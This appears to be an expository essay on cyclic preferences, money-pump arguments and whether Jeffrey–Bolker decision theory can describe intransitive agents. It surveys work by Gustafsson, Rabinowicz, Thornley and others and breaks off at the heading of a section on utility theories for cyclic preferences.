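# Cyclic preferences, money pumps and Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory

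## Cyclic preferences and the question about propositions

An agent has cyclic preferences when its strict preferences form a loop, as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theorists mostly treat such cycles as irrational. The best-known reason is the money-pump argument, on which a trader could lead such an agent through a series of swaps until it has paid for something it could have kept for free. The standard theories exclude cycles by axiom, which leaves open how to describe an agent that has them. The answer may depend on whether the agent's preferences are about gambles with known odds or about propositions such as "it will rain tomorrow".

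Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an everyday example of cyclic preferences. A coffee drinker can have a cup with one, two or three lumps of sugar (A, B and C). She cannot taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, so in each pair she prefers the cup with less sugar. She can taste the difference between A and C, and she prefers C because she has a sweet tooth. So A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, where ≻ means "is preferred to". None of these preferences seems odd on its own, but together they form a cycle because the first two are based on health and the third on taste.

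Philosophers disagree about whether a switch like that is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a similar case with cars, where speed stands out when the agent compares the first car with the second, safety when comparing the second with the third, and beauty when comparing the first with the third. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see no reason why preferences formed this way should fall into a single order. John Broome holds that a fully described car is equally desirable whatever car it is compared with, and that if the comparison changes how the agent sees the car, that change belongs in the description of the option. Someone like the coffee drinker could exist whichever side is right, because the dispute is about what a rational agent may prefer.

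### Complete, transitive, acyclic

A preference relation is the record of which of two things an agent ranks above the other. Decision theorists usually start from weak preference, A ⪰ B, which means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. Strict preference, A ≻ B, is then A ⪰ B without B ⪰ A, and indifference, A ~ B, is both together. The argument about cycles turns on three conditions:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ⪰ B or B ⪰ A (or both).
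- Transitivity: if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C.
- Acyclicity: no chain of strict preferences, however long, returns to its start.

Transitivity implies acyclicity. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, so A ⪰ C by transitivity. C ≻ A is then impossible, because it means that A ⪰ C does not hold. Repeated use of transitivity rules out longer cycles in the same way.

Intransitive preferences need not be cyclic. A second coffee drinker has the same palate and sweet tooth as the first but doesn't worry about sugar. She is indifferent when she tastes no difference, so A ~ B and B ~ C, but C ≻ A. Her preferences are intransitive, since A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C hold but A ⪰ C does not. They are not cyclic, because she has only one strict preference and a cycle needs more than one.

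| Preferences over the three cups | Complete | Transitive | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ C | yes | yes | yes |
| A ≻ B, with C unranked against either | no | yes | yes |
| A ~ B, B ~ C, C ≻ A | yes | no | yes |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | yes | no | no |

A money-pump argument that exploits strict cycles supports acyclicity, but the usual theorems about utility need transitivity, which is stronger. Gustafsson therefore argues first for acyclicity, then for completeness, and only then for transitivity.

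Incompleteness differs from both kinds of intransitivity. An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pair of options unranked and is not indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. A sensible person might have no view on how these compare. Whether preferences can be incomplete depends on what one means by preference. For economists who identify preferences with choices, completeness follows almost automatically, because an agent facing two options ends up with one of them. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and an agent may have made no judgement about a given pair.

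Richard Jeffrey proposed that rationality does not require complete preferences, only preferences that one could complete without violating the other conditions. Most decision theorists have followed this compromise. Preferences with gaps can meet this requirement, but cyclic preferences cannot, because adding comparisons does not remove the cycle. The first coffee drinker would have to give up at least one existing preference.

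### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers

A utility function u represents a preference relation numerically if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ⪰ B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. The coffee cycle has none because it would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no number is greater than itself.

The second drinker has no utility function in this sense either, but numbers can still describe her preferences fairly well. If we number each cup by its lumps and say she prefers one cup to another exactly when its number is higher by more than one, we reproduce all three of her attitudes. Loosening the rule this way doesn't help with the first drinker, because her preferences form a cycle and no set of numbers can give the preferred cup the higher number in every pair.

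Utilities of this kind represent only the order of an agent's preferences. To measure how much an agent prefers one thing to another, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) used lotteries, which assign given probabilities to outcomes. Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. She is also indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If the scale instead runs from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

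This assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences justify the assumption. Write pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. The axioms are then:

1. Completeness, over all lotteries.
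2. Transitivity, over all lotteries.
3. Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ⪰ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ⪰ pB + (1−p)C. A component that two lotteries share makes no difference to their ranking.
4. Continuity: if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then for some p the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C. No prize is so good or so bad that the odds stop mattering.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they maximise the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. A result showing that preferences that satisfy certain axioms can be described by numbers in this way is called a representation theorem.

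An agent can violate the axioms without having cyclic preferences. The economist Maurice Allais described the standard example in 1953. Two lotteries depend on a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. The first pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people prefer the first. But if both lotteries are changed so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, many of the same people prefer the second. The change is the same in both lotteries, so this reversal violates independence. These people may still be able to rank all four lotteries from best to worst. Cyclic preferences are a fairly drastic kind of incoherence because they make such a ranking impossible.

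The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is an "if and only if" result, so every preference relation with an expected-utility representation is transitive, and no agent with cyclic preferences has such a representation. One can still argue about whether a trader could profit from a cycle of lotteries, but the theorem provides no utilities for it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory also takes the agent's probabilities as given. They are part of the description of each lottery, and the agent's own opinion about what will happen plays no role. This suits a roulette wheel but not a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit, who has to judge how far any weather statistics apply to this mountain on this day. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives probabilities, as well as utilities, from the agent's preferences. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes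 this difference between the two theories.

Jeffrey–Bolker theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) and Ethan Bolker axiomatized, also derives probabilities and utilities from preferences. But the preferences are between propositions, which are claims that may be true or false, including claims about what the agent herself will do. She ranks a proposition by how good she expects the world to be if it is true.

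### An exchange in 2025

The question whether cycles have a place in Jeffrey–Bolker theory came up in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, posted there on 4 February 2025, the philosophers Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) argued that Jeffrey–Bolker theory is better suited than Savage's to an agent who is part of the world she reasons about. In Savage's theory the agent ranks acts, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. She has to rank all such assignments, including one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not, even if she thinks no such act could exist. She also has no probabilities for her own acts, because the theory treats acts and states as separate kinds of thing. Jeffrey–Bolker theory avoids both problems because the agent ranks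 propositions instead. She can assign a probability to "I will pick up the pen" as she would to any other proposition, and she doesn't have to rank propositions she regards as impossible.

In the comments on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a reader asked what inconsistent and incomplete preferences would look like in this framework. A co-author replied that the standard version assumes preferences are complete and consistent, but that one can change the axioms and keep propositions as the objects of preference. For incomplete preferences, he recommended Richard Bradley's *Revising Incomplete Attitudes*, which does roughly this. He was less sure about inconsistent preferences, partly because he did not know what kind the reader meant.

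The reader then gave a reason for wanting both: "Inconsistent and incomplete preferences are necessary for descriptive agent foundations." Descriptive agent foundations is the attempt to describe mathematically the agents that exist or could arise, including irrational ones. The reader said that in von Neumann–Morgenstern theory one can describe an inconsistent preference as a cycle open to a money pump, and asked how one would see this in Jeffrey–Bolker theory.

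Bradley's paper does not help because it assumes transitivity throughout. The author pointed to Broome's work in social choice on combining several people's preferences within Jeffrey–Bolker theory, since combined preferences can be intransitive even when each person's are transitive. He was not immediately aware of any work on this kind of inconsistency outside social choice, though he thought there might be some and offered to look. He still expected that one could weaken the axioms and keep most of what he liked about the framework.

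That is one author's recollection in a comment thread, so it is weak evidence that nobody has done the work. In an earlier comment, Herrmann had suggested changing the mathematical framework and then exploring different structures of preference inside the new one. The post argues for the first step, and the gap is in the second, which the reader was asking about.

The reader's comparison with von Neumann–Morgenstern theory needs a correction, because that theory can't represent cycles either. It only offers a familiar setting in which to discuss them. The reader seems to have seen this, since in a later comment they ask for a theorem in the von Neumann–Morgenstern style *after dropping transitivity*, and whether Jeffrey–Bolker theory would support one. They want it in order to describe agents whose preferences are not yet rational but who modify themselves until they are. The blogger niplav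 gives a similar motive for studying how to make inconsistent preferences consistent. Agents grow and develop, niplav argues, and may start out as collections of simpler agents, so there is little reason to expect their preferences to fit the axioms from the beginning. If so, a theory that covers only the finished agent leaves out most of its development.

### Four questions in one

"How to see this in JB?", as the reader put it, contains at least four questions, and they need not have the same answer.

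Preferences can form a cycle over propositions, at least in a minimal sense. The coffee drinker's preferences form the same cycle as before over "I drink the cup with one lump", "I drink the cup with two" and "I drink the cup with three". But "I drink the cup with one lump or the cup with two" is also a proposition, and under the theory she must rank it against the others too, so the cycle is only part of a description of her preferences.

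Utilities alone cannot represent a preference cycle, whether it is over lotteries or propositions. With propositions, though, the cycle may cause a further problem. A lottery's probabilities are specified as part of the lottery, so they don't depend on the agent's preferences. Jeffrey–Bolker theory derives probabilities from the agent's preferences, so a cycle puts her beliefs in doubt along with her desires.

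A trader can exploit cyclic preferences over goods by swapping one cup of coffee for another and charging a penny for each swap. It is much less clear how anyone could exploit cyclic preferences over propositions, which would mean selling, for example, the truth of "it will rain tomorrow". It is also unclear what happens when the agent is certain that the trade on offer cannot take place and so has no ranking for it.

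Another question is whether one can measure how incoherent cyclic preferences are. A yes-or-no axiom does not distinguish a cycle that would cost its owner a penny from one that would cost her savings. The author who answered on LessWrong mentioned *Measures of Incoherence* by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane as work on degrees of incoherence. He did not know whether a Jeffrey–Bolker version existed, and thought someone should write one if not.

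## How a cycle of preferences is exploited

In the example that started the literature, a professor visits her dean in 1955 to settle a contract. Her current offer is a full professorship at $5,000 (A). The dean could also offer her an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank lowers her salary by only $500. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. She pays the dean $20 to exchange A for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. She now has her original offer and is $60 poorer, and she would still pay to exchange A for C.

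Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson, who retells it with these figures in *Money-Pump Arguments*, doubts that they meant it as a case of exploitation. They may only have wanted to show that the professor would regret any choice among the three contracts, since for each one there is another she prefers. Some philosophers still think this is the real fault and losing money is only a symptom. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the name "money pump" in 1965.

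The argument needs only one payment. Suppose the dean makes the first two exchanges for free and charges for the third, leaving the professor with A⁻, a souring of A in which she has less money. If the price is low enough, A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, so she accepts and pays for a contract she could have kept for free.

This works if she judges each offer as though no others would follow. It can also work if she starts with a plan but ignores the possibility that she will abandon it. For each of the three contracts, there is another she prefers, so she needs a rule for choosing among them. One such rule excludes an option only if she prefers some other available option both to it and to everything she prefers it to. The rule excludes A⁻, because A is such an option, but permits A, B and C. She may therefore set out to get B. When she has B and the dean offers A⁻, A is no longer available, so the rule no longer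 excludes A⁻ and she takes it.

### An agent who looks ahead

So far, only the dean has known which offers were coming. Losing to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. According to Rabinowicz in *Money Pump with Foresight*, the argument has to show that the professor's preferences work against her given what she herself knows. She must therefore know the whole series of offers from the start.

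If she does, she can use backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last offer, then at the one before it, and so on back to the present. In the standard pump, the trading ends if she refuses an offer.

1. At the last offer she would hold B and could have A⁻. She would accept.
2. At the middle offer she would hold C and could have B. But she knows that B would lead to A⁻, and she prefers C to A⁻, so she would refuse.
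3. At the opening offer she holds A and can have C. She knows that she would keep C, which she prefers to A, so she accepts.

She makes one exchange and stops with C, so she has not paid for a contract she could have kept. Rabinowicz shows that, with any number of options and rounds, an agent who reasons like this never ends up with something she likes less than what she started with. She correctly foresees where accepting the first offer would lead, and she accepts only if she prefers that outcome to keeping what she has.

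In the autumn of 1997, Rabinowicz found a money pump that exploits even an agent with foresight, which many philosophers had thought impossible. If the agent refuses an offer, the trader repeats it at the next stage. There are always three stages, and what she holds at the end depends only on how many offers she has accepted.

| Offers accepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final contract | A | C | B | A⁻ |

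She prefers each contract in the table to the one on its left, so at the last stage she would accept whatever the trader offered. She knows this at the middle stage, so her choice there only determines whether the final count is one higher, and she prefers that it is. The same holds at the first stage. She accepts all three offers and ends up with A⁻. The proof extends to any number of stages and to cycles of any length, as long as the payments never become large enough to reverse a preference.

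This version has a weakness that the standard pump lacks. Backward induction prescribes that she accept every offer, but it requires her to predict what she would do after refusing one. If a refusal is irrational, it is unclear why she should expect to be rational afterwards. Suppose she expects that, if she accepted the first offer and refused the second, she would also irrationally refuse the third and be left with C. Accepting the second offer would lead to A⁻, which she likes less than C, so after accepting the first offer she would refuse the second and end up with C. If she refused the first offer, she would accept the next two and end up with B. She prefers B to C, so she refuses the first offer and avoids the pump. Her expectation is consistent, because the lapse she predicts would only come after she accepted the first offer, which she now has reason to regard as irrational.

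Rabinowicz thinks an agent firmly committed to backward induction could treat a few such lapses as isolated mistakes, at least in a short pump. Many agents may do this, but it is hard to see why rationality would require all of them to.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's upfront money pump, from 2020, removes the difficulty by putting the payment first. The professor holds A and gets up to three offers, but this time accepting any of them ends the trading.

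| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A⁻ for A | A⁻ | she will end up with B | accept |
| B for A | B | she will end up with C | accept |
| C for A | C | she keeps A | accept |

She would take C at the last offer. Knowing this, she would take B at the second, and knowing that, she takes A⁻ at the first. In effect, she pays the trader to leave before he can offer her the other contracts. She could keep A for free by refusing all three offers, but she knows she would not.

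Every choice that backward induction prescribes here ends the trading, so the argument does not depend on how she would behave after an irrational choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* proves by contradiction that she cannot reach the last offer without choosing irrationally. Suppose she could. She would then still be rational at the last offer and would take C. She would know this at the second offer, so it would be irrational for her to refuse B there. But she can reach the last offer only by refusing B, which contradicts the supposition.

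Suppose she could reach the second offer rationally. Refusing B would then be the irrational step, so she would accept B. But if she would accept B, it was irrational to refuse A⁻ at the start, because she prefers A⁻ to B. This contradicts the supposition, so she must accept A⁻.

The construction also works for longer cycles. If A₁ ≻ A₂ ≻ … ≻ Aₙ ≻ A₁, the trader first offers A₁⁻ for A₁, then A₂, then A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, and by the same reasoning she makes the first payment. If her preferences would stay the same when the same sum of money was added to every option, he can also extend the scheme until she pays more than $1,000,000. Gustafsson thinks the size of the loss doesn't affect the argument, although it would matter for measuring how inconsistent she is.

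In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty applies dominance reasoning to a modified pump. This is another way to answer the objection that the agent would foresee the exploitation and refuse to trade at all.

### What the upfront pump assumes

All of this depends on principles beyond the cycle itself. Gustafsson lists the ones he needs, and his conclusion would not apply to an agent who could reject any one of them.

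| Assumption | Content | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Souring | If she prefers X to Y, there is a souring X⁻ such that X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y | Gives the trader a price she will pay |
| Backward induction | At offers she can reach without an irrational choice, she takes account of what she would choose later | Leads from the cycle to the first payment |
| Separability of the tree | Whether a choice is rational depends only on what she can still reach | Prevents old plans and lost chances from affecting later choices |
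| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep by walking away | Makes the payment a failure of rationality |
| Possibility | The series of offers could occur | Provides a situation in which her preferences lead her to pay |
| No rational luck | If preferences would force her to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation | Extends the verdict to agents who never meet such a trader |

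Without the souring assumption, an agent could escape the pump easily, because she could prefer A to B and still refuse to pay even a penny to exchange B for A. The LessWrong post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that arbitrarily small payments need not exist. A dollar might be too much, and there might be nothing smaller that she cares about. The trader could ask for a small chance of a dollar instead, but the post argues that arbitrarily small chances need not exist either, because someone has to generate them physically.

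Gustafsson proposes a version that uses chances in place of small payments. The trader then profits only some of the time but still risks nothing. If the objection is sound, it covers only agents whose preferences are too weak for them to pay even the smallest price anyone could charge, which excludes the professor, who would pay $20.

The last row of the table makes this an argument about rationality. Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational cannot depend on which situations she encounters, so it doesn't matter that nobody is likely to meet this trader. For the same reason, he isn't troubled by evidence that people do not let others pump them indefinitely. If they stop because they have changed their preferences, they have done what the argument implies they should do. On this defence, however, the argument gives no reason to expect agents with cyclic preferences to do badly in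 practice.

The possibility assumption is less certain to hold for propositions than for ordinary options such as contracts and cups of coffee. Even for ordinary options, it is doubtful in some cases, where whether it holds depends on how one describes the outcomes.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

The professor might say that she prefers A⁻ to B but does not prefer "A⁻ when I could have kept A" to B. If the lost opportunity is part of the outcome, she can refuse the first offer in the upfront pump without going against any preference. But anyone can give this reply. If outcomes can be described in unlimited detail, any sequence of choices is consistent with acyclic preferences, because one can always add a detail that distinguishes two occurrences of A.

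Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Broome had earlier proposed to distinguish outcomes whenever it is rational to *prefer* one to the other. The two rules differ when outcomes are so unlike that rationality requires the agent to leave them unranked. It would then be irrational to prefer either, so Broome's rule treats them as one outcome, which seems wrong.

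An example of Broome's shows how the rule works. A man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. Staying at home isn't cowardly when the alternative is Rome, so one might treat it as a different option in each case, which leaves no cycle. Now suppose he also prefers mountaineering to "staying at home when Rome is the only alternative". This creates a cycle, but nobody could offer him that choice, since mountaineering would then be an alternative as well.

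Gustafsson replies that the agent may rationally care about cowardice, and that the list of alternatives matters only because it affects whether he is a coward. The outcome is then "staying at home without being a coward", and someone could offer him a choice between that and mountaineering, so the trader can exploit his cycle after all.

The coffee drinker seems to be a problem for this rule. Rationality may require her to be indifferent between cups that taste the same to her. One lump would then be the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one would not be the same as three. Gustafsson answers that she can tell the cups apart indirectly. A cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three, while a cup with two tastes the same as a cup with three, so she can distinguish one lump from two by comparing each with three.

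The professor's case depends on whether she may care about having been able to keep A. Gustafsson thinks not. Once A is out of reach, its loss is a sunk cost and gives her no reason to prefer B to A⁻. In the upfront pump the loss is in the future, but he thinks this makes no difference, because she already knows that she won't end up with A.

In an example from the economist Mark Machina, the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, even though Benjamin no longer has a chance of getting it. Gustafsson explains this by saying that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat unfairly". This seems right, but it means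 that his rule depends on a prior view about which differences are worth caring about, and he accepts that this takes him beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. Someone who thinks it reasonable to mind being exploited will not accept the money pump as a neutral test of her preferences.

### Plans and self-regulation

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another way to avoid being pumped, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even if she would have chosen otherwise without the plan. In the upfront pump, the professor would plan to refuse every offer and keep A. The plan is hardest to carry out at the last offer, when she holds A and can have C, which she prefers.

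Gustafsson finds six explanations in the literature for why she would stick to the plan, and rejects them all. She might act against her preference for C, but if her preferences already reflect everything she cares about, she has no reason to. She might revise her preferences so that she no longer wants C, but then she escapes exploitation by giving up her cyclic preferences. Or adopting the plan might make her unable to accept C, as Odysseus was unable to leave the mast. But the original problem doesn't include a way to bind herself, and if we add one, the trader can make it expensive to use.

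McClennen also suggested that she might have a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that anything she cares about belongs among her overall preferences, so the suggestion amounts to saying that "A, as planned" is a better outcome than A. This raises again the question of what she may care about, and he doesn't think having adopted a plan is a reason to follow it. The sixth answer is that she keeps to a plan whenever she does not prefer to abandon it. This doesn't help here because she does prefer C, but it matters a lot for agents with incomplete preferences.

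Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resoluteness. He denies that being resolute changes the decision problem, because the agent faces a new decision at each offer and could still depart from her plan. But he regards resoluteness as a form of self-control, which people have to different degrees and can train. An agent who has it should take it into account when deciding what to do, though her present choice may still be rational if she lacks it.

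He also points out that resolute choice helps an agent only if she can pick an outcome to aim for. He calls a cycle benign if some of its members are worth choosing when all are available, and vicious if none are. If the cycle is vicious, a resolute agent has no plan to stick to.

Arif Ahmed's 2017 defence of cyclic preferences relies on self-regulation. A self-regulating agent avoids any option that might lead by permissible steps to a result she would not have chosen from the full list, if she can. The professor would not choose A⁻ from a list that also contained A, B and C, so she refuses the first offer and avoids the loss.

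Gustafsson objects that the proof for the upfront pump also applies to her and implies that refusing is irrational. Ahmed replies that she would at least avoid exploitation. This is true, but the dispute is about whether her preferences are rational. Ahmed also suggests that she should pick an option that, given what she would do later, leads to a result she would choose from the full list. Gustafsson thinks this comes close to assuming self-regulation in order to defend it.

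Another pump exploits self-regulating agents directly. The professor is about to receive one of the three contracts in a draw that gives each a 1/3 chance. Before the draw, the dean offers to reduce the value of whichever contract she gets, giving her A⁻, B⁻ or C⁻. If she refuses, he will offer after the draw to exchange A for C⁻⁻, B for A⁻⁻, or C for B⁻⁻, where the second minus sign marks a further reduction. The reductions are small enough that she would accept any of these exchanges.

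Refusing therefore gives her an equal chance of each contract with two reductions, while accepting gives her an equal chance of each with one. She prefers one reduction, so she accepts, although she could have had the original draw with no reduction by refusing both times. Self-regulation does not help her choose, because both options lead to results she would not choose from the full list.

The example also shows that cyclic preferences conflict with very modest rules about gambles. The original draw and the draw followed by the exchange offer the same chances of each contract, but the exchange makes every contract worse, so the original draw seems better. Yet whichever contract she draws, the exchange gives her something she prefers to it, so the draw followed by the exchange seems better too. She has to give up one of these two ways of comparing gambles, which do not conflict for an agent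 without cycles.

### Exploitable but perhaps not irrational

Rabinowicz proved that foresight doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences from exploitation, but he denies that this shows she is irrational. He thinks one should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its effects. If she compares options in several respects, she may have good grounds for each preference in the cycle, and she still has those grounds even if someone could profit from her preferences.

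He draws a comparison with a principle called Reflection, which requires that, on the supposition that I will assign a claim probability 1/2 tomorrow, I assign it probability 1/2 today. Someone who expects to be brainwashed into being too sceptical has good reason to violate Reflection. Suppose that, conditional on her assigning the claim probability 1/2 tomorrow, she assigns it 3/4 today, and that she thinks there is a 1/5 chance that her probability will fall to 1/2.

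A bookmaker sells her a bet for 1 that pays 5 if her probability for the claim falls. He also sells her a bet for 15 that pays 20 if the claim is true, with a refund if her probability does not fall. If it does fall, he buys the second bet back for 10. Each deal is fair by her opinion at the time, but she loses 1 whatever happens. If her probability falls, she gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second; otherwise, she loses the 1 she paid for the first bet. If a persistent bookmaker can exploit her without showing her to be irrational, perhaps exploiting the professor does not show irrationality either.

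Rabinowicz concedes that the cases differ, since the professor does not expect her preferences to get worse. Gustafsson gives this difference more weight. When two people exploit each other's weaknesses and both lose, one can blame the conflict between their aims. There is no such conflict in the professor's case, because she has the same preferences at every offer and each of her later selves knows what the earlier ones did. A weaker form of Rabinowicz's position still stands, which is that effects alone should not decide the matter.

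Bales (2017), in *Expanding the bounds of rationality*, argues that when an agent falls for a money pump, we should by default blame her way of deciding rather than her preferences. For the upfront pump, this means finding fault with backward induction or with the principle that only the options still available to her matter. Neither is obviously mistaken, but both are easier to dispute than the claim that it is foolish to pay for what one already has.

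Money-pump arguments may also prove too much. Suppose an agent just prefers more money to less. A trader offers her an endless series of improvements, and she may stop at any point and keep what she has. If she never stops, she loses everything she gained and pays a little more. Every offer looks worth taking, so her harmless preferences seem to lead to a loss.

Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept every offer. If it did, she would know at the start that accepting leads to a loss, and she would refuse. But wherever she stops, stopping later would have been better, so missing an improvement can't be a sign of irrationality. His argument therefore has to rest on the narrower fault of paying for what one could have kept.

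### From cycles to transitivity

All these pumps need a cycle of strict preferences. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic argument therefore doesn't cover the other ways of being intransitive. For example, the upfront pump does not work as it stands on the second coffee drinker, for whom C ≻ A while A ~ B and B ~ C, because she isn't willing to pay for every step.

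One remedy is to turn her indifferences into preferences by making some cups slightly worse. It needs an extra premise: if she is indifferent between X and Y, she prefers X to any souring of Y. Since C ≻ A, there is a souring of the three-lump cup such that C ≻ C⁻ ≻ A. She is indifferent between B and C, so by the premise B ≻ C⁻. There is then a souring of B such that B ≻ B⁻ ≻ C⁻. She is also indifferent between A and B, so A ≻ B⁻. The result is a cycle:

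A ≻ B⁻ ≻ C⁻ ≻ A.

The premise is a special case of transitivity, and people who reject transitivity often reject the premise too. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and remain indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson admits that assuming the premise against such a person begs the question. He replies that indifference unaffected by small costs behaves like a gap in the person's preferences, for which he has a separate money pump.

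Another remedy, which he first published in 2010, uses gambles whose prizes depend on which of three events occurs. Mongin calls this the most interesting attempt so far to extend the argument. For the second coffee drinker, the gambles are:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | C | A | B |
| G₂ | A | B | C |
| G₃ | B | C | A |

The extra premise here is a dominance principle. She prefers one gamble to another if it gives her something she ranks at least as high in every event, and something she prefers in an event with positive probability. In event 1, G₁ gives her C and G₂ gives her A, and she is indifferent between their outcomes in the other two events, so G₁ ≻ G₂. Similarly, G₂ ≻ G₃ because of event 3, and G₃ ≻ G₁ because of event 2. She now has a strict cycle, so the upfront pump applies.

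Unlike the other premise, this one doesn't beg the question, because the usual examples of intransitive preference don't count against it. But it requires her to care about which event gives her which cup. If the three events are equally likely, each gamble gives a 1/3 chance of each cup, so all three are the same lottery in von Neumann–Morgenstern terms. An agent who considers only the overall chances would be indifferent among them.

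Either remedy handles any loop made up of weak preferences and at least one strict one, but not an agent who prefers A to B and B to C while leaving A and C unranked. So Gustafsson also needs completeness to get full transitivity.

### What the theorems leave open

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else expose itself to a needless loss. Some writers on artificial intelligence have claimed that "coherence theorems" show this. The axioms and conclusions of the representation theorems do not refer to exploitation, so the theorems do not establish whether an agent that violates transitivity will lose money.

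Connecting the axioms with exploitation requires money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how agents choose over time. A money-pump argument for acyclicity alone does not establish transitivity or completeness.

One reply is that some proponents of money pumps care less about whether anyone would exploit the agent than about the inconsistency that a hypothetical pump reveals, as the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* observes. Gustafsson's own view is close to this. The reply does not answer Thornley's point about the theorems, because a hypothetical pump needs the same assumptions as a real one.

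The more substantial disagreement is about completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to A⁻ but leaves both unranked against B. She could exchange A for B and then B for A⁻. Neither exchange gives her something she likes less than what she gives up, yet she ends up with A⁻ instead of A. But she could equally well keep B, so a trader can't rely on her to make the second exchange.

Gustafsson constructs a reliable money pump. The agent starts with A, and the trader offers her A⁻, then A⁻⁻, then B, then B⁻, stopping as soon as she accepts an offer.

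- At the last offer she might keep A or take B⁻, since she has no preference between them.
- At the third offer, refusing B might therefore leave her with B⁻, and could not lead to anything she prefers to B. She takes B.
- At the second offer she might take A⁻⁻ or go on to get B.
- At the first offer, refusing A⁻ might leave her with A⁻⁻, and could not lead to anything she prefers to A⁻. She takes A⁻, and has paid for A.

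The argument depends on a rule of caution, which says that she should not pass up an option when doing so might lead to something worse and could not lead to anything better. Gustafsson derives this rule from further principles. One is that if a sequence of choices is irrational but her beliefs and preferences are not, some choice in the sequence must be irrational. Another is that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what she will in fact do later.

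Thornley answers that an agent with incomplete preferences can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. If she follows it here, she refuses A⁻, so she may not take A⁻⁻. She then refuses B, so she may not take B⁻, and she keeps A for free. The policy never requires her to act against a preference, because whenever it rules out an option, she has another that she likes no less.

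Gustafsson had already rejected a similar idea in his discussion of resolute choice. When an agent has to choose between A and B⁻, B is no longer available, and he sees no reason why having refused B should count against B⁻. This is the separability assumption, which Thornley's agent violates. Her policy seems fairly harmless, since it only settles choices that her preferences leave open. The same policy would not help the professor, because if she has given up A and holds B, she would have to refuse A⁻, which she prefers to B.

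Another attempt to close the gap, made in online discussion of incomplete preferences, appeals to dominance. The proposed rule requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if it gives her something better in some event and, in every other event, something that she ranks at least as high *or leaves unranked*. A critic pointed out that this rule creates cycles. Suppose she leaves A and B unranked, even when either is made slightly better (A⁺, B⁺) or slightly worse (A⁻, B⁻). The first of two gambles gives B⁻ on heads and A⁺ on tails, and the second gives A⁻ on heads and B⁺ on tails. The rule then requires her to prefer B to the first gamble, the first gamble to A, A to the second gamble, and the second gamble to B.

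A defender replied that the critic had changed the state of nature between comparisons, but under the rule as stated here, all four comparisons can use the same coin toss. Gustafsson's dominance principle does not produce this cycle, because it requires the agent to rank the better gamble's prize at least as high as the other gamble's prize in every event, and a pair of prizes she has not ranked does not meet that condition.

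## Utility theories for cyclic preferences over lotteries

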